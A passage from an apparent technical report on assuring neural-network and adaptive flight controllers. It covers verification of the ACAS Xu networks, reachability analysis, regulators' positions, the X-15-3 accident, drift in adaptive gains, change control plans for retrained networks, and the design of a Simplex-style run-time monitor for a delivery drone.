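Reluplex searches for an exception, meaning an input in R for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score or ties for it. If no such input exists, the property is proved. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and a standard technique, the simplex method, can check whether that on-off pattern allows an exception. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns, far too many to check one by one.

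Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of "on" and "off" neurons. It first allows violations of the on-or-off rule, finds numbers that satisfy everything else, and then repairs the neurons whose outputs are wrong. It tries "on" and "off" separately only for a neuron that it has to repair repeatedly. It also rules out cases by calculating ranges. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − 1 and x lies between 0.6 and 1, the result lies between 0.2 and 1, so the neuron is always on.

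Katz and colleagues proved the property for 42 networks in about eight hours of computing. They left out three networks that handle cases where the aircraft would stay vertically separated the longest, because "clear of conflict" can be correct there. For another property, the solver found exceptions in most of the networks it checked, and each exception is a specific input that an engineer can examine.

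Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN are much faster because they calculate ranges for a whole layer at once on graphics processors and split the problem only where the ranges are too wide. In recent verification competitions, the best tools have solved nearly all the ACAS Xu problems within a time limit of about two minutes each. They can also verify networks with millions of parameters, though usually only for small changes around one input.

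The drone's network has 128 neurons, fewer than the 300 in one ACAS Xu network, so useful proofs are realistic, although its 20 inputs make large regions harder to cover. The makers should run the proofs on the rounded version of the network that will fly. Even then, the solver's own rounding can make a proof wrong. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that tiny arithmetic errors can produce inputs that violate a property the solver has "proved".

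### From the network to the flight

In the ACAS Xu example, the two aircraft are at most about 550 m apart and approaching each other at nearly 600 m/s, so they will meet in less than a second. The network is right not to report "clear of conflict", but if the aircraft are at the same height, a turn at that point will hardly help. The proof covers only one piece of advice, while safety depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft responds.

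The same gap exists for the delivery drone. Suppose a solver proves step 3 of the safety argument, that the network always commands full braking in the contingency volume, but worn motors can slow the drone by only 4 m/s². With the planned delay of 1 second, a drone that enters at 15 m/s overshoots the volume by about 3 m, even though the proof is correct and the network gave the right command.

Reachability analysis tries to close this gap by following every possible flight at once:

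1. The engineer chooses a set of starting states, such as every position and speed at which the drone might enter the contingency volume.
2. A tool calculates a range that contains every command the network could give from those states.
3. The tool applies all those commands to all those states, using equations for the drone's motion, and obtains a set that contains every state the drone could reach a moment later.
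4. It repeats the calculation from the new set.

If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the drone is safe for the period covered. If a later set also fits inside the starting set, the same reasoning repeats, so the drone is safe indefinitely.

The distance a drone needs to brake in a straight line can be worked out by hand. If the drone enters at 14 to 15 m/s, begins to slow after 0.8 to 1 second, and decelerates at 4.7 to 5 m/s², it stops in 30.8 to 38.9 m, which is always within the 40 m limit. If the lowest deceleration is 4.5 m/s², the longest stop is exactly 40 m. Maintenance staff can therefore keep the drone within the limit by replacing the motors before deceleration falls below 4.5 m/s².

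Real cases are harder because wind, tilt and the network's commands interact. To keep the calculation manageable, tools enclose the possible states in simple shapes that are slightly too large. A box around all possible positions and speeds, for example, may include a drone that is both furthest out and fastest, even if no real flight combines the two. The excess can grow at every step until the shape touches the unsafe region and the tool can no longer prove that the drone is safe. Engineers can reduce the excess by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, but this takes more computing. The ARCH-COMP tool competition has included a model of a four-rotor drone with twelve state variables, but only for a few seconds of flight.

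Bak and Tran (2022) applied a related method to ACAS Xu in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that only flew straight, all of which favoured the system. They still found cases in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice collided. The result concerns the neural version of an early prototype and does not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. Researchers had been proving properties of these networks for years, but the proofs had not ruled out collisions.

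### Whether process and proofs are enough

The FAA doubts that a well-documented learning process is enough for approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that ED-324 emphasises how developers build a network over how the finished network performs. The FAA wants requirements for measurable characteristics such as expected error, confidence in the output, and sensitivity to small input changes. It also expects evidence that the deployed system meets them.

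SAE International and EUROCAE reply that their draft is based on performance, sets thresholds for acceptable error, and limits the risk by stopping at level C. The draft also requires developers to verify the trained network, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The FAA still has the better argument on the main point, because a careful process can produce a bad network and nobody can detect this by reading the network's parameters.

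Proofs have a different weakness because they cover only the properties someone thought to write down. Step 3 doesn't cover how the drone behaves when it isn't near the edge. Zheng and colleagues argue that a verified property is useful in practice only when it is connected to the requirements of the whole system. An engineer could prove hundreds of facts about the drone's network without showing that the drone stays inside its volume. Proofs also don't correct errors in the simulator, so a reachability analysis that uses the wrong equations for wind will give the wrong answer, however rigorous it is.

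EASA's position is more cautious than the designer's claim. It initially accepts machine learning only in items below levels A and B, and does not relax its requirements for a network that is just one part of a larger system. It expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic. EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, and describes its aim as finding concrete ways to comply with learning assurance. Neophytides likewise considers good technical performance insufficient without several other safeguards, including a predictable fallback.

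For an advisory tool like Collins's, process evidence and tests may well be enough, because a pilot considers each recommendation. The delivery drone's designer also needs evidence about the closed loop, even with proofs about the drone's network. That evidence comes from flight tests and, where possible, reachability analysis. A run-time monitor can compensate for some of the remaining uncertainty.

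### What the drone's designer would submit

SORA does not list documents for neural networks. The designer's own declaration may be enough at SAIL III, but not at SAIL IV. The amount of detail in this table is a judgement about what a careful authority would want:

| Evidence | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Limits on wind, load and speed, with a range for each network input | Also the combinations of conditions, and how training covered them |
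| Training | A record of the simulator, reward and network version, kept for inspection | The full record, with simulator results compared with measured flights |
| Trained network | Results on unseen simulated flights and with disturbed inputs | Also error bounds, and proofs of key properties such as braking |
| Flight computer | Comparison of its commands and timing with the trained network's | Also software evidence at a level agreed with EASA |
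| Closed loop | Flight tests, up to 3,000 hours if the operator wants credit for them | Reachability analysis of critical manoeuvres, with flight tests in support |
| Safety argument | A few pages linking hazards to evidence | A full safety case, open to challenge at each step |

A SAIL III designer who prepares only the declaration and keeps no training record would struggle if an authority asked the questions that EASA (2026) has suggested for applicants. These include how representative the data are, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after approval.

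Small drone companies may find even the software evidence difficult. EUROCAE acknowledges that many newcomers struggle to interpret DO-178C, and another of its working groups is writing a lighter standard for lower-risk aircraft. The group planned to have a draft ready for consultation in 2026 and intends the standard to cover AI.

At SAIL IV the designer also has to settle three questions with EASA before doing most of the work. One is the assurance level of the flight-control software. If the possible consequences of an error put the software at level A or B, EASA's initial policy would rule out the network unless a different design made those consequences less severe.

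The drone's degree of automation is also unclear. EASA separates systems that act under human oversight from those with limited or no human intervention in real time. The drone's pilot can order it to land but cannot correct a motor command, so either description could apply. NPA 2025-07 covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

The hardest part to assure is the network's training by reinforcement learning, which neither the second issue of the concept paper nor the first issue of ED-324 fully covers. The designer would have to agree a special method with EASA. The designer might avoid this by recording the trained controller's commands in millions of situations and using supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table in much the same way. But the copy would reproduce the original's mistakes, and EASA would have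 good reason to ask how the designer knew that the recorded commands were safe.

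## Assuring a controller that changes after approval

Tests and proofs of a frozen network no longer apply to the delivery drone once its network changes. The network could change during a flight, in the adaptive version that the makers want, or between flights, when they retrain it to fix a fault or to suit a customer with awkward parcels. Engineers have time to test a retrained network before it flies. But in-flight adaptation changes the controller while it is keeping the drone in the air, so the makers have to show beforehand that every controller it could become is safe.

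Engineers were flying adaptive controllers by the late 1950s, and one of these early systems played a part in a fatal accident.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (13.7 km), and on some flights it climbed almost out of the atmosphere. Its tail surfaces worked well in thick air but had almost no effect in thin air, so no single controller setting suited the whole flight. The most important setting was the gain, which is how far the controller moves a surface for a given error in the aircraft's rotation. An aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low and oscillates if it is too high.

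Pilots chose the control gains on two of the three X-15s. On the third, X-15-3, a system called the MH-96 set them automatically. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it monitored the controller's output at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It raised the gain while oscillations there were small and lowered it when they passed a threshold. By design, the MH-96 therefore operated close to instability. It had no neural network and adapted only one gain for each axis of rotation. It also switched on small rocket thrusters when the gain was high, because a high gain indicated thin air.

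According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots rated the MH-96 about equal to the fixed-gain system in most phases of flight, and better in thin air. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their movement. Large signals had also saturated the electronics and hidden the oscillations that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose instead.

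On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the order of events:

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An electric motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
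| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 44 s | The aircraft passes its highest point, about 261,000 feet (80 km) |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters but leaves the MH-96 on |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
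| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts driving the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they can move |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues blame the arcing, not adaptation, for starting this sequence. They note that managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams had also switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and later he seems to have read it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground controllers kept telling him that he looked good, although their data had been erratic since the first minute. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it when they saw clear signs of a malfunction.

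The MH-96 may have made the early drift worse. Electrical noise could lower its gains, and the automatic thrusters depended on a high gain, so the arcing probably weakened Adams's control as well as disturbing his instruments. The system contributed most clearly to the breakup. According to Barshi and colleagues, the rapid movement of the tail surfaces produced the loads that broke up the aircraft, and Adams would probably have prevented the breakup by turning the MH-96 off when he took manual control. He had already lost control in the spin, but the adaptive system removed any chance he still had of recovering.

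*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Very few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so the absence of other fatal accidents is limited evidence that it is safe.

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in a simulation. They had no flight recording, so they took the order of events from a history based on radio transcripts. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the gains began to oscillate. Adams recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft did not. The match is suggestive, but the 80% figure is an assumption,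 and Barshi and colleagues do not include such a loss in their list of causes. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) wrote only that the interplay of aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

### A gain that creeps upwards

Adaptation can also go wrong without an electrical fault or a pilot's mistake. Suppose that x is the delivery drone's height error in metres, and that the controller commands a climb rate u that takes effect after 0.05 seconds:

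dx/dt = u(t − 0.05), where u = −k·y

Here y is the measured error, which is x plus fast sensor noise, and k is the gain. The adaptive rule is

dk/dt = γy²

The rule raises k while the drone is off its target height, so with a perfect sensor k would settle as the error disappeared. But if the sensor noise has a root mean square of 0.1 m, y² averages 0.01 even when the drone is at its target height. With γ = 10, k then rises by about 0.1 per second for as long as the drone flies.

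This loop is stable only while k is below π/(2 × 0.05), or about 31. At that gain the drone bobs up and down five times a second, and the delay is a quarter of each cycle, so corrections arrive just late enough to keep the motion going. At higher gains, the corrections make the motion grow. If k starts at 1.4, it reaches the limit after about 300 seconds, so a four-minute test flight would end before the instability that a five-minute delivery would run into. Once the drone is unstable, the growing error raises k even faster.

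Engineers can stop the creep in several ways, each with drawbacks. One is a dead zone, which switches adaptation off while the measured error is below a threshold, say 0.3 m. This stops k from creeping if the noise never exceeds 0.3 m. But if the noise follows a bell curve, about one reading in 370 still falls outside the dead zone, and k reaches the limit in nearly three hours instead of five minutes. If rain then doubles the noise, that time falls to about two and a half minutes. The controller also never adapts to a real error smaller than 0.3 m.

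Another way is to cap the gain k, perhaps at 15. The gain still rises to the cap in a little over two minutes and stays there, so the controller passes about ten times as much sensor noise to the motors as it did at the start. Choosing a safe cap also requires knowing the delay. If a slower processor increased the delay from 0.05 to 0.11 seconds, the loop would be unstable at a gain of 15.

Leakage steadily pulls the gain back down. If the rule becomes dk/dt = γy² − 0.02k, the noise pushes k up and the leak pulls it down until they balance at k = 5. But leakage also removes useful adaptation. Most of any increase fades within a minute, so if a worn propeller needs a higher gain, the drone has to keep making errors to maintain it. Leakage also fails if the noise rises above about 0.25 m, because the balance point is then above 31.

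Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) raised this kind of problem with the adaptive methods of their day in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Theorists had proved those methods stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer's equations captured all of the machine's dynamics. Rohrs and colleagues showed that when the equations left out fast dynamics, a command that varied at certain frequencies or a small persistent disturbance at any frequency could raise the gain without limit. They concluded that engineers could not use the methods with confidence.

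In the height example, the delay is the missing dynamics and the noise is the disturbance. Without the delay, the drone would be stable at any positive k. A designer who left the delay out of the model could therefore write a correct proof that the modeled loop is stable, and the real drone would still fail after five minutes.

Later methods build in protections of this kind. Dydek and colleagues replaced the simulated MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that pulls its parameters back once they exceed a preset size. It also doesn't adapt to errors that arise only because a tail surface has reached its limit, the kind of saturation that made the MH-96 fail. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as an undamaged one.

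From this they concluded that today's controllers would have flown every X-15 mission without incident. That goes well beyond their result. They tested one assumed failure, and a better controller would not have fixed Adams's display or made the ground controllers abort. The new design also used more measurements and had a carefully designed fixed controller underneath the adaptive part. They did not report how the fixed controller performed alone, so some of the improvement may have come from it or from the extra measurements rather than from adaptation.

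### Neural networks on an F-15, simpler rules on an F/A-18

NASA later tested whether adaptation could help pilots keep control of damaged aircraft. A fixed controller flew the agency's NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. When the aircraft did not respond as a reference model predicted, a neural network that changed its own parameters in flight added corrections.

The engineers simulated two failures in software. The first altered the feedback to the small wings near the nose, which changed the aircraft's stability. The second froze one of the two stabilators, the moving surfaces at the tail, so a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching effect and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that pilots flew in formation with the stabilator failure, with and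 without adaptation. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots tended to set off a rolling oscillation as they tried to correct the aircraft's motion.

The network's complexity was one obstacle to approval, so NASA's next experiment used much simpler rules. In 2011 engineers tested three adaptive designs in ten research flights on a modified F/A-18 fighter. The simplest design changed one parameter in pitch and one in roll. The second used a more elaborate rule to update the same parameters, and the third added another parameter to each axis. Two pilots compared all three with a fixed controller while the engineers simulated failures, including a frozen left stabilator and pitch commands that also caused roll.

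The simpler designs improved performance and pilots' assessments about as much as the F-15's neural network had. The flights also showed several ways a pilot and an adaptive controller could work against each other, and the engineers found design changes to deal with them. A likely cause is that both adapt to the same problem. If the aircraft responds weakly, the pilot pushes the stick further while the controller raises its gain, and together they overcorrect.

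Pilots usually rate an aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (control will be lost). NASA used it to compare nine control laws on a remotely piloted model of an airliner with two simulated failures. Adaptive laws gave the greatest overall benefit. But one pilot gave all the ratings, over eight flights, so they can't show how much ratings would differ between pilots.

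These tests provide encouraging evidence about adaptation after damage, when a fixed controller is most likely to be wrong. They provide much less evidence about thousands of ordinary flights, when adaptation has little to correct and noise can make the parameters drift. The delivery drone's pilot does not steer, so conflict between pilot and controller is less of a concern. But if the makers add an adaptive gain to the neural network, the gain and the network could overcorrect together in much the same way.

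### Limiting the adaptive part

NASA has since put adaptive control on a large rocket, the Space Launch System. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the rocket borrows ideas from the X-15. VanZwieten, Orr and colleagues describe how the rocket's adaptive component developed up to the Artemis I launch on 16 November 2022. A conventional controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive component multiplies that controller's response by a gain that is normally close to one. Steering errors raise the gain, unwanted vibration lowers it, and a term called leakage returns it towards one.

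The MH-96 searched for the edge of instability on every flight, whereas the rocket's component does little unless something goes badly wrong. NASA also tried the component on an F/A-18. VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues report in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode* that it suppressed an unstable vibration of the airframe.

A similar limit can apply to a neural network. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, simulated an F-18 recovering from extreme motion, such as a spin. A network trained by reinforcement learning proposes movements of the control surfaces, and a conventional law corrects them:

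u = u_learned + ζ·u_fixed, with ζ between 0 and 1

The engineers limit the size of the learned command and make the fixed law strong enough to overcome the largest allowed command together with the worst expected disturbance. The network is then another bounded disturbance in the stability proof, so the proof doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works. In 1,000 simulated recoveries from random starting conditions, the aircraft consistently reached its target attitude with a small error. The combined controller also oscillated less than either the network or the fixed law alone.

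The factor ζ scales the fixed law, not the learned command, so an engineer who lowers ζ to give the network more freedom also weakens the part that provides the guarantee. The proof requires a limit, known in advance, on the error in the network's command. This network is frozen after training, so the simulation supports the idea of bounding a learned command but does not test learning in flight.

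The delivery drone's makers could use the same principle for their adaptive version. They could keep the neural network frozen and let the drone adapt only six numbers, a thrust correction factor between 0.8 and 1.2 for each motor. All six would start at 1 at every take-off. The makers could then test the drone at all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of the extreme values and include the whole range in a reachability analysis. They would also have to limit how fast the factors change, because a control loop that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable when the setting changes quickly.

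This limits what adaptation can achieve. A propeller that loses 15% of its thrust needs a factor of about 1.18, which is within the range. One that loses 30% needs 1.43, which is outside it, so the drone would have to land or switch to a backup.

### What aviation authorities allow

In late 2026, aviation has no established way to approve a flight-critical network that keeps learning in operation. ED-324, the FAA's roadmap and EASA's learning assurance all start with frozen networks. An applicant can still ask the authority to agree to special conditions, but would have to propose most of the evidence without a standard to follow.

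Authorities routinely accept controllers whose gains vary in flight according to a table, for example with airspeed. Engineers calculate and test those gains beforehand, so the controller never uses an untested setting. The drone's six bounded factors come close to this, which gives its makers a reasonable case. A network that could change all of its roughly 5,900 parameters in flight would be much harder to defend.

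At SAIL III, the designer's declaration can be enough, so an adaptive controller could enter service without anyone outside the company examining how it adapts. The operator should still tell the authority that the controller adapts, because its 3,000 test hours may cover many different settings.

### Agreeing updates in advance

Medical regulators have gone further than aviation authorities in planning for retraining. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes before making them. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

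A plan has three parts. The maker first describes the intended changes, such as retraining a program that finds strokes in brain scans so that it also works with a new scanner. A modification protocol then sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update, and what results it must achieve. Finally, in an impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another submission. The authorisation doesn't cover changes outside the plan or versions that fail the tests. Plans can cover automatic updates as well as those that engineers make by hand, but the device must keep its intended use.

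Aviation and road rules divide the responsibility differently:

| Rules | How an update reaches users |
|---|---|
| US medical device with an authorised plan | The maker releases it after it passes the tests in the plan |
| EU-certified aircraft | An approved design company can approve minor changes itself; EASA normally approves major ones |
| Cars under UN Regulation 156 | The maker checks whether the update affects an approved feature, and if so asks the authority to extend the approval |
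| Cars in the US | The maker certifies its own compliance; the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect |

In European aircraft certification, a change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as strength, reliability and operational characteristics. Retraining a network that drives the motors would be hard to classify as minor, even if the makers only wanted to fix one rare fault. UN Regulation 156, which applies in places including the EU and Japan, requires vehicle makers to have an audited process for managing updates. This suits cars that receive many small updates, but it doesn't set out in advance what a retrained network must achieve.

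A change control plan would suit the delivery drone better than either system. The authority could examine the tests once, before the makers have a particular update to defend. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a high-risk system that continues to learn changes in ways the provider specified at the original assessment. But the plan would be harder to write for the drone than for a stroke detector, whose maker can run each new version on the same stored scans and compare the results. The drone's actions alter what its sensors measure next, so recorded flights can't show where a new network would have taken it. Its plan would also need simulations and real flights.

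Plans can also reward persistence, much as restarting a count of flight hours can. If an unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing the tests and the makers train 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The plan should therefore make them report every version they tested, and use new test flights for the final check.

### What survives retraining

Suppose that the makers retrain the delivery drone's network to carry parcels that hang further off-centre. The network keeps its size and its inputs, but nearly all its parameters change. Some of the old evidence is unaffected, and some describes a network that no longer flies:

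| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Population map and sheltering | Still valid for the same routes |
| Parachute tests | Still valid if the drone's weight and speed limits are unchanged |
| Motor life | Valid unless the new network works the motors harder |
| Crew training | Mostly valid, but pilots need to know if the drone now behaves differently |
| Comparison of the simulator with real flights | Valid for conditions it covered, so the makers must add off-centre loads |
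| Code that runs the network | Valid, apart from the effects of rounding the new parameters |
| Simulated flights and proofs about the network | Void, but the makers can run the same tests and proofs again |
| Reachability analysis | The drone's equations may survive, but the makers must recalculate the result |
| Flight hours without a loss of control | Useful for the motors and procedures, weak for the new network |

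Developers can replace much of the lost evidence quickly, but flying the hours again is expensive. Computers can repeat 100,000 simulated flights and a proof about braking in hours or days, which is a good reason to automate both before the first approval.

The makers could keep more of the old evidence by limiting how much the new network may differ from the old one. They can run a solver on both networks together to try to prove that their tilt commands never differ by more than 1° for any input in the operating domain. If the proof succeeds, and the old network always leaned the drone back by at least 27° when it had to brake, the new one will lean it back by at least 26°. In level flight, this reduces the braking from about 5 m/s² to about 4.8 m/s². From 15 m/s, with a delay of one second, the drone would stop within 38.5 m instead of 37.5 m. That is still inside the 40 m contingency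 volume, so the old argument about braking would still hold.

A bound this tight may be impossible to meet for a large change, and if the old network handled off-centre parcels badly, the bound would stop the new one from handling them much better. The makers could then require close agreement only for centred loads and treat off-centre loads as new. Small differences can still build up over a long flight, so the bound supports an argument about a short manoeuvre like braking much better than one about a whole delivery.

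A fleet of ten needs more than a month to fly 3,000 hours, so if the makers retrain the network every month, no version will reach that total, however safe the fleet's record looks. They would do better to group minor improvements into one or two releases a year, fly each new version over farmland first, and keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

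## Designing the run-time monitor

Each time the makers retrain the delivery drone's network, some of their evidence about it no longer applies. They would therefore like to base part of the safety argument on a component that stays the same. A run-time monitor watches the network during flight and intervenes when the drone comes too close to a safety limit. It can be much simpler than the network and can stay unchanged through many retrainings.

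### A simple controller behind a complex one

Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody fully understands and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. To sort a list of numbers, the company can run the fast program, check that its output is in order and contains the right numbers, and run the slow program if the check fails. The final list is then always correct, even if the fast program has errors.

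Lui Sha and colleagues applied this idea to controllers in their Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts with a simpler one that engineers can verify, and switches to the simpler one when necessary. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to 1998 and its first use in aerospace to 2001, when Sha described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Zheng and colleagues still propose Simplex in 2026, for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

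The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for aircraft, F3269. Its current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It has five parts:

| Part | What it does | On the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work without having met aviation's design standards | The neural network |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the trusted parts use them | Compares satellite position with the motion sensors |
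| Safety monitor | Decides which controller is in charge | Calculates whether the drone can still stop in time |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source at a time | A few lines of code |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system within its limits | A hand-written controller that brakes to a hover |

The standard sets a limit that the system must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it, where the monitor acts. For the delivery drone, the limit is the edge of its operational volume. If the drone crosses that edge, the monitor and its backup have failed in ASTM's terms, and under SORA this is a loss of control.

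The untrusted controller can also be a person. ASTM's example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. The pilot flies freely until impact is imminent, perhaps because the pilot has passed out from high acceleration. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft up, and the pilot gets control back once the flight path is clear.

Designers may use such a system only in conditions where they have shown that both the monitor and a backup work. If the delivery drone's makers have shown that the backup can brake in winds up to 8 m/s, but the drone is allowed to fly in winds up to 10 m/s, they have to improve the backup or lower the wind limit to 8 m/s.

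### When to switch

A company can throw away a badly sorted list and start again, but a bad flight command has already moved the drone by the time anyone can judge the result. The monitor therefore has to look ahead. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the drone within its limits. The monitor may leave the network in charge only if

every state that the drone could reach before the monitor can next act is in R

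whatever the network commands in the meantime. R is usually smaller than the safe set defined earlier, because that set assumes the best available control and R assumes one particular backup.

A monitor should also allow for the time its checks take. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, show that the monitor should look ahead by two check intervals plus the time needed to stop the system, because one interval can pass while the monitor computes its answer and another before the next answer is ready. This works only if each computation finishes within one interval.

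Suppose that the delivery drone flies straight towards the edge at its top speed of 30 m/s. The check intervals, the age of the position reading and the time needed to tilt backwards add up to a delay of 0.5 seconds, after which the drone brakes at 5 m/s². It needs

30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 5) = 15 + 90 = 105 m

The monitor must therefore act when the drone's distance from the edge is 105 m plus the largest possible position error, or 108 m if the error can reach 3 m. The contingency volume is only 40 m wide, so at this speed the monitor must act while the drone is still on its normal route.

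Wind and worn motors change the figure considerably:

| Case | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air, braking at 5 m/s² | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |
| Weaker braking, 4 m/s² | 15 m | 112.5 m | 127.5 m |
| Tailwind of 10 m/s | 20 m | 160 m | 180 m |
| Both | 20 m | 200 m | 220 m |

The tailwind matters most because it raises the speed over the ground to 40 m/s, and braking distance grows with the square of that speed. Even 180 m may be too little, since the wind keeps pushing the drone towards the edge as it slows. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 105 m would be safe on a calm day but would trigger far too late in a tailwind that the operating domain allows.

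At lower speeds, the network can accelerate the drone during the delay, which increases the distance it needs to stop. At 15 m/s, a monitor that assumes constant speed would act 30 m from the edge. But if the network is accelerating the drone towards the edge at 5 m/s², the drone reaches 17.5 m/s before it starts to brake and needs almost 39 m in total to stop. The monitor should therefore act 39 m from the edge, almost as soon as the drone enters the contingency volume.

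This conflicts with the earlier design, in which the network starts to brake up to a second after entering that volume. The monitor would override the network every time, even when the network was about to brake correctly. ASTM asks designers to set the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. The best remedy here is to train the network to slow down earlier, so that it normally stays clear of the threshold.

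The distance a drone needs to recover depends on its speed towards the edge, not its total speed. A drone flying parallel to the edge at 30 m/s can turn towards it during the delay, but at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² it needs little more than a metre to recover. The monitor can therefore allow fast flight along a fairly narrow corridor.

The designers also have to decide when the monitor should return control to the network. If it does so as soon as the drone is back inside the threshold, the network may steer straight out again, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. ASTM calls this chattering. One way to prevent it is to return control only once the drone is, say, 20 m inside the threshold.

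### Correcting commands gradually

A switch leaves the network alone until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a smoother response. It gives each state x a number h(x) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the delivery drone, h can be the distance that would be left over if it braked fully from now on:

h = d − v²/2a

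Here d is the distance to the edge, v the speed towards it and a the strongest braking, 5 m/s². A real filter would also subtract the delay and the position error, which are left out here for simplicity. The filter then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left. It can never fall faster than h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

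If u is the commanded acceleration towards the edge, the requirement becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At 15 m/s, with α = 0.5 per second, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the edge | Margin h | Limit on the command |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 77.5 m | None in practice |
| 60 m | 37.5 m | Accelerate at no more than 1.25 m/s² |
| 52.5 m | 30 m | Do not accelerate |
| 40 m | 17.5 m | Brake at 2.1 m/s² or more |
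| 22.5 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter changes the network's command as little as the limit allows. At 40 m, it replaces a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² with braking at 2.1 m/s², but it does not change a command to brake at 3 m/s². When several commands interact, such as tilt and thrust, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the smallest overall change.

A larger α lets the drone approach faster and brake later, so the filter behaves more like a switch. The choice of h matters even more, because the filter can keep the drone safe only if the drone can carry out every command the filter might have to give. If h were just the distance d to the edge, with α = 1 per second, the filter would allow 30 m/s at 30 m from the edge and then require braking at 30 m/s², six times what the drone can do.

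### Flight tests on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a filter from this family on VISTA, an F-16 jet modified for testing flight software. The team worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School and completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft throughout, with instructions to try to break the limits. An AI pilot can also fly VISTA, but the filter did not supervise one in these tests.

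The filter blends two commands instead of making the smallest possible correction:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level 180° turn. The filter repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state, and h is the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. Far from the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over. Blending needs less computation than the usual optimisation, but near a limit it dilutes harmless commands.

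| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
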